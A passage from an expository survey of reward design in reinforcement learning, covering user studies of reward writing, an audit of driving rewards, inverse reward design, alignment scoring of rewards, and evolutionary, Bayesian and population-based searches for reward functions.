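Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on 53.5% of pairs of rewards, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing which rewards worked best with one discount factor is therefore almost no help in predicting which will work best with another. The rankings for PPO and A2C agreed more than those for any other pair of algorithms, and for both the best of the 107 rewards was the sparse one that copies the metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

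Random variation between runs also lowers these correlations, since ten runs per reward can easily misrank two similar rewards, so Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases. Across 1,000 further runs, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 13,000 fed steps with γ = 0.99 and 94,000 with γ = 0.8, so chance cannot explain that difference. In another case, the first ten runs had exaggerated the difference. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN scored 232,000 and A2C 107 in those runs, but they averaged about 139,000 and 15,000 in 30 further runs.

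The repeats also show that a reward can do well in several contexts. The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] ranked first with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05. Booth and colleagues then ran it 1,000 times in three other settings and compared it with the top-ranked reward in each. The table gives the average number of fed steps.

| Setting changed | Reward that first came top there | Its average | Average of [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
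|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 88,000 | 107,000 |
| γ = 0.5 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 99,000 | 101,000 |
| Learning rate 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 77,000 | 54,000 |

With γ = 0.8, a reward selected in another context clearly beat the local winner, the reward that had scored best in that context. The local winner had the highest of 5,196 averages, each from only ten runs, so luck probably contributed to its score. With the higher learning rate, however, the same outside reward lost badly. Overall, the local winner did significantly better in 16 of 18 such comparisons. A designer can reduce the risk of choosing a reward that works well in only one context by testing it in several, but this multiplies the number of training runs.

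Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that anyone may tune as a setting of the learning algorithm. In 2009, Singh and colleagues proposed a similar separation between the task metric and the reward.

### Watching thirty people design a reward

Booth and colleagues also recruited 30 people from four US research universities and gave each an hour to solve Hungry-Thirsty. Participants chose the four reward values, an algorithm and its settings, trained agents, looked at graphs and recordings of the results, and tried again. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination. Each received $40, plus $10 if an agent trained with their submission came in the top ten.

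The paper calls these participants experts, but passing an in-depth class on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify. They were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates.

To test whether a submitted reward encoded the task, Booth and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for it and checked whether that policy ate as often as the policy for the sparse reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. The first 12 participants had a six-by-six grid, and the researchers switched to a four-by-four grid after seeing them struggle. With food and water in opposite corners, the rewards failed for eight of those 12 participants and for eight of the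 18 who used the smaller grid.

Participant 23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners. It gives a hungry agent 0.5 per step for not being thirsty, so an agent can earn nearly 0.5 per step by staying at the water and drinking. In the four-by-four grid, adjacent corners can be 3 steps apart. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth between food and water then earns roughly 0.6 per step, more than it would by staying at the water. When the corners are 9 steps apart, thirst usually returns before the agent arrives, and going back and forth earns only about 0.4 per step. During the session, the participant had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea because the agent would collect it at the water.

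Participant 25 followed the most common line of reasoning, which was to rank the states from best to worst and score them in that order. Being neither hungry nor thirsty got 1, being only hungry got 0.3, being only thirsty got −0.35, and being both got −1. These scores look sensible for a single moment, but the learner adds them up, and each trip to the food ends with a walk back to the water while hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step. If the walk takes 9 steps, the learner loses 9 points, slightly more than it gains from an average spell of eating. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step without the walk, so the best policy is to drink forever.

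83% of participants described scoring how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit a state. Booth and colleagues consider this neglect of accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards. The explanation fits the examples well, but it comes from an analysis of what people said. A firmer test would be to remind half of the participants that rewards add up and check whether they write better reward functions than the other half.

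Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. They could have avoided the problem by using the task's metric as the reward. People therefore seem to shape rewards out of habit even when they don't need to, at least when they know they have an hour and can win a bonus.

Booth and colleagues report that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards, but this figure covers only the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them overfitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents under every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if one of that participant's earlier rewards beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps with at least one algorithm.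 That threshold averages four fed steps per 200-step episode over 5,000 training episodes.

Some of the differences were much larger. With DDQN, an earlier reward of participant 20 averaged about 28 fed steps per episode, while the submitted one averaged 0.2. But the test leaves out half of the formal definition. It doesn't check that the submitted reward did better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so someone who simply chose the worse reward would also count. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over all three algorithms, the share fell to 46% (11 of 24). Participants also had little reason to care about other algorithms, since their bonus depended on how the reward performed with the algorithm they submitted.

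The finding about invalid rewards is stronger because it does not depend on a threshold or a choice of algorithm. But it comes from a single toy task in a short session. Professional designers with weeks to work on a reward may catch such mistakes, though their rewards usually have more than four numbers.

### Auditing published rewards for driving

Published work gives some idea of what designers produce when they have more time. Knox and colleagues audited papers from leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They reconstructed ten of the rewards in detail, mostly by writing to the papers' authors, and devised eight sanity checks to judge them. A designer can apply all but one of the checks without training a policy; the exception looks for loopholes in learned behaviour.

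The first check is for unsafe shaping. The designer asks whether each reward term measures an outcome that people care about or encourages a particular way of driving. A term that encourages a way of driving needs either a shaping method with a proven guarantee or a persuasive argument that it does no harm. Most of the papers used shaping, and it is often easy to think of a situation where it would backfire. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In a paper on a racing game, the researchers acknowledged that their car missed the best line because the reward kept pulling it towards the centre of the track.

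The second check compares the reward's ranking of two trajectories with a ranking that people agree on. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, which almost anyone would prefer. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

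One of these seven was a reward for driving round a simulated roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car earns its speed in metres per second and loses 0.1. A collision costs 10. At 5 metres per second, half of a 125-metre route takes 125 time steps, so the calculation is

125 × 5 − 125 × 0.1 − 10 − 1 = 601.5,

where the last 1 is a penalty for leaving the lane before the crash. The parked car loses 0.1 on each of 500 steps and ends with −50. At this speed, the penalty for a collision is worth only about a fifth of a second of driving. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting in these calculations, but using this reward's own discount factor of 0.99 would not change the order.

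Two rewards passed this check, and the third check examines how much risk they accept. It adds a trajectory in which the car arrives safely. Suppose that driving succeeds with probability p and ends in a crash otherwise. There is some value of p at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Here G is the return of a trajectory. If p is above this indifference point, the reward favours driving. The designer can then compare the indifference point with a level of risk that people would accept.

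One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. This gives three returns:

- success: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

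Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes about once for every five successful crossings. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is about 0.11 km of driving per crash, counting half a crossing for the crash itself. The other reward that passed the second check rates driving and not driving equally at about 1 km per crash. Even this stricter reward allows a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States who are over the legal alcohol limit.

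This implies that the drunk teenagers drive about 2,000 km per collision. To require that standard at the intersection, the collision penalty would have to be roughly 180,000 instead of 10. An untrained car crashes often, so with a penalty that large it may learn never to move, because staying still does score better than driving badly, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

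A car trained with a reward that fails these checks may still crash less often than the reward would tolerate. In the roundabout example, a full trip without a crash earns 1,225, about twice as much as a trip that ends in a crash, so the learner still has a reason to avoid crashing. The danger is greatest when safety conflicts with something else that earns reward, such as speed, or when the learner cannot find a safe way to drive. The calculations also depend on Knox and colleagues' assumptions about speeds and distances, and the racing game should not be held to real safety standards. But those assumptions would have to be very different to raise the figure of 110 metres per crash to an acceptable level.

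The fourth check looks for loopholes by asking whether the reward encourages any bad behaviour that the trained policy shows. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that trial and error had already removed them. This is a point in favour of the method. The remaining four checks only give warnings:

- The reward leaves out something people care about, such as passengers' comfort.
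- Two terms measure the same outcome, such as a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs.
- The designer has tuned the reward by trial and error.
- The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end a run.

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when the designer watches the agent and changes their mind about what the task metric should be.

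Knox and colleagues' own attempt to write a better reward shows how difficult it can be to choose a metric. They considered measuring progress as the fraction of the route completed. This measure gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half of its trips and cancels the others before they start, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money so that terms with different units can be added. Some of the prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 for preventing a death. Anyone running a search for driving rewards would also have to decide how to measure progress and how to combine different outcomes before the search could score its first policy.

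### Treating the written reward as evidence

Since designers often write rewards that work only in some situations, one response is to stop taking the written reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward R, given the written reward R̃ and that environment M:

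P(R | R̃, M) ∝ P(R̃ | R, M) · P(R).

P(R) is the prior probability that R is the true reward. P(R̃ | R, M) is the probability that a designer whose true reward is R would write R̃ for M. It is higher when the behaviour R̃ produces in M scores well under R.

Suppose, for example, that Participant 23 had tested their reward only with food and water close together, where it leads the agent to fetch food. The designer might then want the agent to eat as much as possible, or might want exactly what the four numbers reward. These goals call for different behaviour only when food and water are far apart, a case the designer never considered. In that case, an agent that treats both goals as possible can act cautiously or ask, while one that takes the reward literally will stay at the water.

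*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extends this to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the method treats them all as evidence about a single underlying goal. In Hungry-Thirsty, this would mean writing one set of four numbers for adjacent corners and another for opposite corners. Booth and colleagues' results show the appeal, since at least 11 of their 30 participants wrote a reward that worked with adjacent corners but not with opposite ones. Booth and colleagues regard their finding as support for this line of work.

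A learned reward still needs to be checked. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to evaluate one when the true reward is unknown, and they suggest applying their sanity checks to learned rewards too.

### Scoring a reward before training

A designer who can rank a few trajectories can also check a reward against the whole ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which trajectory is better in each of several pairs, and a program compares these answers with the returns under the reward. The score is a version of Kendall's tau, so 1 means complete agreement:

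σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

In the paper's example, a car's return is 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A risky policy that arrives 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the person's ranking matches the ranking by return in the other five, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The calculation needs no training run. Potential-based bonuses do not change the score if the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

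Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in Hungry-Thirsty with 11 practitioners. Participants saw pairs of rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and chose the reward in each pair that fitted the ranking better. Each participant did this without the coefficient, with it, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. To find the right answer, the researchers trained agents under both rewards with three related algorithms and many settings.

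| Help given | Share of choices that led to better policies | Reported mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so reading the rewards helped only a little. With the coefficient, participants also took about half as long on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

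The study's design gave the coefficient a considerable advantage. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so participants saw a score that measured how closely each reward matched the metric used to decide the right answer. In a real project, someone has to rank the trajectories, and the study did not count that time. Choosing between two finished rewards is also much easier than writing one.

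In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the return of each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient.

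The researchers then trained agents under each participant's final reward. With the coefficient, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% without it and 100% under the reward supplied with Lunar Lander. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but the groups were tiny. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which with five people implies that one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have been much smaller. Still, most of these practitioners, all with a master's degree or a PhD, failed to find eight workable weights for a standard task.

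The coefficient saved little tuning, as participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore used a program to adjust the weights to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient on all 148 pairs. Agents trained under the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, about as often as under the rewards that people had tuned with the coefficient. This automated the tuning, but it still required the eight features supplied with the task and a person to compare the clips.

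Participants could make so many changes because they did not train an agent after each one. The HumanoidBench searches described earlier needed about 35 minutes of GPU time per reward. At that rate, 44 trials would take about 26 hours, though a designer can do other work while they run. None of these studies measured how many working hours a company spends on a reward. Booth and colleagues did not ask about this in their survey, and Knox and colleagues recorded how designers had worked but not for how long. Claims that automated search saves a certain amount of expert labour therefore have no baseline from industry.

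## Experiments with evolutionary and black-box search

Muslimani and colleagues' program could tune the Lunar Lander weights without training a policy for each change, because a person had already compared the landings. Most reward searches have no such comparisons, so they have to train a policy under each candidate reward. The simplest searches treat training as a black box and use only the score that each reward produces, so they work with any learner and any metric that a program can compute, even one that only counts wins.

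### One generation of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a set of candidates, called a *population*, and improves it in rounds called *generations*. Suppose a designer wants a simulated four-legged robot to run as far as possible in 20 seconds. The reward at each step is

a·(forward speed) + b·(uprightness) − c·(effort),

and the search has to set a, b and c. The candidates and scores in this table are invented.

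| Reward | a | b | c | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 m |
| B | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1 m |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7 m |
| D | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4 m |

The search replaces B and D with variations on A and C. *Crossover* combines parts of two parents, so a new candidate E might take its first two weights from A and its third from C, which gives (1.0, 0.5, 0.5). *Mutation* makes a small random change to one parent, so F might copy A but lower b to 0.3. The search then trains a policy under each new reward. If E's robot runs 9 metres and F's runs 15, F leads the population and is likely to be a parent in the next generation.

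Each of these six training runs gave the search very little information. For reward B, it received only the number 1. A designer watching the video might have seen the robot standing still to collect the bonus for being upright, and would have known which weight to cut. A reward can also score well in a single run by luck. If F's robot would average only 11 metres over many runs, the search has promoted a reward that is worse than A.

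Other black-box methods differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of each untried candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search can then try candidates with high predicted scores, or ones whose results would be especially informative. The method works best when there are only a few numerical weights to tune and similar weights tend to produce similar scores.

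### Letting natural selection supply the reward

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Each organism in their simulated world inherited two neural networks, with initial weights set by evolution. The action network chose the organism's behaviour and changed through learning during its life. The evaluation network rated the organism's situation, and these ratings supplied the learning signal. An organism whose evaluation network rated dangerous situations highly would learn to seek them out and would probably leave few descendants.

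Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

Ackley and Littman's experiment needed no task metric, because an evaluation network spread if the organisms that inherited it survived and reproduced. But the researchers determined what survival required when they built the world. To use this approach to get a robot to lift a cube, a designer would also have to build a world in which robots that lift cubes reproduce more. Ackley and Littman were not trying to solve that problem, and Niekum (2010) notes in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that they analysed their results only as evolutionary biology.

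### Evolving reward programs

Niekum wanted to use evolution as a design tool. Singh and colleagues could test every candidate in Hungry-Thirsty because each reward was four numbers from a short list of values. A reward that can depend on the whole state has far too many possible forms to test them all, so Niekum used *genetic programming*, which evolves programs instead of lists of numbers.

His system, PushGP, evolves programs that work on a stack, which is a pile of values where each instruction acts on the top. For example, a program might consist of the instructions

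fed, thirsty, 0.04, multiply, subtract.

The first three instructions put values on the stack, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The fourth replaces the top two values with their product, and the last subtracts this product from the value below. The result is a reward of 1 for being fed, minus 0.04 for being thirsty. A mutation that changes 0.04 to 0.1 adjusts a weight, while one that changes "thirsty" to the agent's horizontal position creates a different kind of reward. Crossover replaces a stretch of one program with a stretch of another. The search can therefore produce terms that the designer never listed, as long as their inputs are available.

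Niekum scored each reward over a range of Hungry-Thirsty environments with food and water in different corners. When programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward beat the best one from Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, because evolution was not restricted to their coarse list of values. Adding the agent's position produced a slightly better reward still. The search with position lagged behind the search without it until about the tenth generation, then overtook it. Adding two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, slowed the search relatively little. Niekum described these results as early, and they come from a toy problem for which a good reward was already known.

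In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, a longer paper from the same year, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggested that reward search might be particularly useful when the agent faces many different environments, when its environment changes over time, or when its life is short. In his bibliography of genetic programming, William Langdon comments that the gain seems slight in a fixed world but larger in changing worlds and for short-lived agents. This fits Sorg and colleagues' explanation that a different reward can help by compensating for the agent's limitations, since a learner with plenty of time in an unchanging world has fewer limitations.

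Gulčíková's (2025) master's thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared evolved rewards with randomly generated ones to test whether evolution was necessary. It used genetic programming to evolve an extra shaping reward for a sparse-reward version of CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Agents were trained with two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and in some cases learned up to 15 times faster with the evolved shaping than without any. Random shaping functions also helped, and evolution's advantage over them appeared mainly with PPO. Some of the improvement over the sparse reward therefore probably came from having a denser signal, whether or not it was evolved.

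Gulčíková argues that defining good training may be easier than writing a reward function. The metric in the thesis favoured high final performance and smooth learning with little sudden forgetting. Someone still had to choose these qualities and how to combine them. The evolved reward functions also worked when Gulčíková changed the physics of CartPole without retuning the learner's settings.

### Rewards that change during training

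A search that starts a new training run for every candidate reward function is impractical when one run takes hundreds of thousands of games. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, avoided this by changing rewards while the agents were learning. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

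The designers wanted agents that win, but each player takes 4,500 actions in a game and gets a single result at the end. Agents trained only on wins, draws and losses learned nothing. The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, so Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent a table with its own reward for each of 13 events. They then searched for tables that led to wins, in a procedure called *population-based training*:

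1. Thirty agents learn at the same time by playing with and against each other.
2. From time to time, the procedure compares an agent with another from the population and estimates from past games which would win.
3. If the comparison goes clearly against one of them, that agent copies the other's policy, rewards and learning settings.
4. Each copied number then has a 5% chance of a change of 20% up or down, and the agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

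Each of the 13 rewards has a 5% chance of changing, so a copy has fewer than one changed reward on average. Four increases of 20% roughly double a reward (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). These changes never turn a reward into a penalty, so the search's initial tables determine the signs.

Over about 450,000 games, the initially large reward for picking up the opponents' flag shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. Presumably a beginner needs encouragement to find the flag at all, and a competent player no longer does. A fixed reward cannot provide this changing guidance. However, others cannot simply reuse the final 13 numbers as a reward function, because a new agent trained from scratch on them would miss the early rewards that helped the original agents get started.

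A pair of the trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. After 12 hours of practice, two professional games testers won only 25% of their games against a pair of agents. Agents that used the game's standard points as their reward stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players.

The searched rewards were only one reason for this. The search also tuned the learning rate and several other settings, and the agents had a new design that let them process events on two timescales. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore tested reduced versions of the system. One used population-based training but kept the standard points as its reward, and another searched for its rewards but lacked the two-timescale design. Comparing these two gives the best indication of what the searched rewards added, and comparing the second with the full agent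 shows what the two timescales added. In ratings based on a large tournament, the full agent was the strongest version.

Jaderberg and colleagues also describe the method as greedy. An agent whose reward slows its learning at first may lose its games and copy a rival before the reward's benefits appear. They also found it hard to keep the population diverse. Both problems limit how far the search can move from its initial rewards.

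Choosing the metric took almost no judgement here because the rules of the game define winning. Few tasks outside games have such a clear rule for success.

### Tuning the reward or tuning the learner

When a robot learns badly, its designer can change the reward or keep it and change other settings, such as the learning rate and discount factor. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) compared these two approaches on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant (a four-legged body), Walker (a two-legged one), Humanoid, and Humanoid Standup, in which the body has to get up from the floor.

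Faust and colleagues kept the terms of the standard reward for each task and searched only for their weights. Walker had three weights and each of the other tasks had four, covering progress, effort, impacts and staying alive. Their method, AutoRL, starts with random weights and chooses later ones with a Gaussian process. They call it evolutionary, although it has no crossover or mutation. Each search trained up to 1,000 policies, 100 at a time.

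In the rival search, the same optimiser tuned the learning settings while the reward kept its standard weights. Both searches were run with two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, and two task metrics, a simple one (distance travelled or height reached) and the return under the standard reward. Tuning the reward beat tuning the settings in 12 of 16 comparisons, winning on both metrics for all four tasks with SAC and for Walker and Humanoid with PPO. The difference was usually small on the simpler tasks. On Humanoid with SAC, the agent with the searched reward travelled 489% farther, or nearly six times as far.

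This is good evidence that reward weights are worth tuning, but the reward search was easier than the search it was compared with. It covered three or four numbers, whereas the other search covered seven settings for SAC and 11 for PPO, and a thousand trials cover a small space much more thoroughly than a large one. Faust and colleagues also never tuned the reward and the settings together, so their results do not show whether a reward chosen with the default settings would still be best with improved settings.

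The weights themselves are hard to interpret. This table gives the ones that the search found for Humanoid with distance as the metric.

| Term | Weight with SAC | Weight with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Control effort | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Impacts | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Staying alive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The weight on impacts relative to speed is nearly 12 times as large with PPO as with SAC. The two algorithms may need different rewards, as Booth and colleagues' results in Hungry-Thirsty suggest. But many combinations of weights may also work about equally well, and luck may have decided which one ranked first among 1,000 trials. To find out, one would have to train several more agents with each algorithm under both sets of weights.

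Faust and colleagues also found that a metric can be too sparse for the outer loop. For Humanoid Standup, they used the height the body reached, which gives partial credit, instead of whether it reached a standing height of about 1.4 metres. Few agents stood up, and many got stuck at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A metric that counted only standing would have scored all of these as equal failures, giving the search no basis for ranking them. In their earlier work on robot navigation, the researchers could use a sparse metric because some of the goals were close and easy to reach.

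The metric thus needs some shaping too, and the partial credit it gives can affect the outcome. With height as the metric, the best SAC policy rose steadily to just above a kneeling position. With the standard return as the metric, the best one stood up fully but then kept falling over and getting up again, so neither policy would satisfy someone who wanted a robot that stands up.

Faust and colleagues conclude that a simple metric can replace much of the hand-tuning, since agents selected for distance or height did about as well overall as those selected by the standard return. This seems right for the weights, but the reward terms came from rewards that other researchers had already written and tested.

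### Searching for curiosity algorithms

The weights Faust and colleagues found apply only to one kind of simulated body. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues searched for programs that calculate a curiosity bonus and could be used in very different environments. A curiosity bonus is an extra reward for reaching situations that are in some sense new to the learner.

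Human researchers have designed several such bonuses. One of them, random network distillation, feeds each state the agent visits to two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy the first one's output. The bonus is the difference between the two outputs. It is small for familiar states, because the second network has been trained on them, and larger for new ones.

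Alet and colleagues built a programming language from the parts of such methods, including neural networks, memories of recent inputs and measures of distance. The parts adapt automatically to the environment, so the same program can handle camera images or a list of joint angles. Programs could have up to seven operations.

Testing every program in a demanding environment would have taken decades of GPU time, so the researchers saved computation in several ways:

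- They gave pairs of programs the same made-up data and removed duplicates. They also removed programs whose networks could satisfy their training objective while ignoring the input. About 52,000 programs remained.
- They tested these in a simple room, where an agent moved for 2,500 steps and scored a point for each different cell it visited.
- They predicted each program's score from the scores of the ten most similar programs already tested, judging similarity by how often each operation occurred. The search usually tried the program with the best prediction next. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.54, but this was enough to find most of the good programs early.
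- They stopped a run if the agent had fallen clearly behind the leading programs at the same stage.

Alet and colleagues' search tried 26,000 programs in 13 GPU-days, and only about 0.5% were clearly better than the rest. The best program, which had just five operations, trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows, then applies the network to the states before and after each move. The bonus is large when the two predictions differ. The network gradually learns to imitate the agent's policy, so the bonus roughly rewards moves between states where the agent behaves differently. Alet and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this bonus, and suggest that researchers would have thought it too simple to work.

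The bonus then had to be combined with the reward for the task. From 2,500 candidate formulas, a separate search on Lunar Lander chose

r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T)·i + (t/T)·r] / (1 + i),

where i is the bonus, r is the task reward, t is the current step and T is the length of the agent's life. At the start, when t = 0, this equals i, so the agent is driven by curiosity alone. At the end it equals (i² + r)/(1 + i), which is close to r if the bonus is small.

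To find out whether the simple room was a useful test, Alet and colleagues ran the 2,000 best programs on Lunar Lander and on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. More than 90% of the programs that did significantly well in the room also did well on each of these tasks. They then ran the top 16 programs on Ant and on Hopper, a one-legged jumper, over lifetimes 200 times as long as in the room. The table gives the range of one standard deviation around each group's mean reward.

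| Source of the bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant values or random noise | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| The 16 programs found by search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Three methods published by researchers | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The searched programs clearly beat the constants and the noise, and did not differ significantly from the published methods. That is impressive for programs selected only for how well they explored a single room. However, each program had only two runs in these environments, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference from the published methods. Alet and colleagues also used fixed learning settings for PPO, and did not test whether tuning them would have helped as much as the bonus. Their language was built from parts that researchers had already found useful for curiosity, so the search started with a good deal of human knowledge.

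### Tuning the cost of a controller

Engineers can apply the same kind of search to the quadratic costs described at the beginning. In *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016) used Bayesian optimisation to tune a linear quadratic regulator for a seven-joint robot arm balancing a pole. They tuned two parameters in one problem and four in another. After each experiment on the robot, their method updates a Gaussian process with the measured performance, then chooses the next experiment that is expected to give the most information about where the best parameters lie. It is designed to need as few experiments as possible.

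One reason to search for a cost function, even when the designer already has a performance measure, is that the controller is calculated from a model of the machine, and the model is never exactly right. Suppose the motor in the earlier one-dimensional example is twice as strong as the designer believes, so a push of u moves the object by 2u. The designer wants to minimise the total of x² + u². The usual calculation with weights q = r = 1 gives a gain of 0.62. On the real motor, starting from x = 10, this controller has a total cost of about 146.

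A search could keep the faulty model and vary r, measuring the total of x² + u² on the real motor each time. It would settle on r = 3.4, which gives a gain of 0.41 and a total cost of about 121, the lowest any gain can achieve on this motor. The larger r compensates for the error in the model, even though the designer cares about effort no more than before. The searched rewards similarly compensated for the faulty models of the wind and the dark room in Sorg and colleagues' agents.

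Each trial also requires little beyond the experiment that tests the new controller, because the search can calculate that controller at once. There is no lengthy training process with its own settings, so Faust and colleagues' comparison between tuning the reward and tuning the learner has no equivalent here.

### Flexibility and the number of trials

A larger set of candidates may contain a better reward, but a search with a fixed number of trials is less likely to find it. The table shows how four of these projects dealt with the problem.

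| Project | What the search could change | Trials | Comparison with tuning the learner's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco and colleagues | 2 or 4 tuning parameters | Experiments on a robot | Does not apply |
| Faust and colleagues | 3 or 4 reward weights | Up to 1,000 policies per search | Reward search won 12 of 16 |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | 13 event rewards, plus learning settings | 30 agents in one long run | Full agent rated above a population trained on the standard points |
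| Alet and colleagues | Whole programs of up to 7 operations | 26,000 programs, many stopped early | None, settings fixed |

If Faust and colleagues had spread 1,000 trials evenly over a grid, they could have tested five values of each of four weights. With 13 weights, they could not have tested even two values of each. A Gaussian process does better than a grid because it uses the results for one set of weights to predict the results for similar ones. Population-based training saves computation by letting an agent with a new reward start from a policy that is already good.

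Programs are harder to search because, as Alet and colleagues point out, adding or removing a single operation can completely change what a program does. They could run 26,000 trials only because each one was short. At the 35 minutes per reward needed on HumanoidBench, the same number of trials would take about 630 GPU-days instead of 13.

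## Experiments with rewards learned by gradient

Evolution and the other black-box methods use only the score from each training run. But most modern learners update their policies by a known formula, which researchers can differentiate to calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy, and therefore the task metric. This derivative, called the *meta-gradient*, has a component for every parameter of the reward, so a search can adjust a neural network with over a million weights, whereas Faust and colleagues' searches set three or four parameters.

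### Differentiating through one update

Let θ be the policy's parameters and η the reward's. J_η(θ) is the expected return under the learned reward, and J(θ) is the expected return under the true reward, which serves as the task metric. A *policy gradient* learner changes θ in the direction that raises the return it is training on:

θ′ = θ + α∇J_η(θ).

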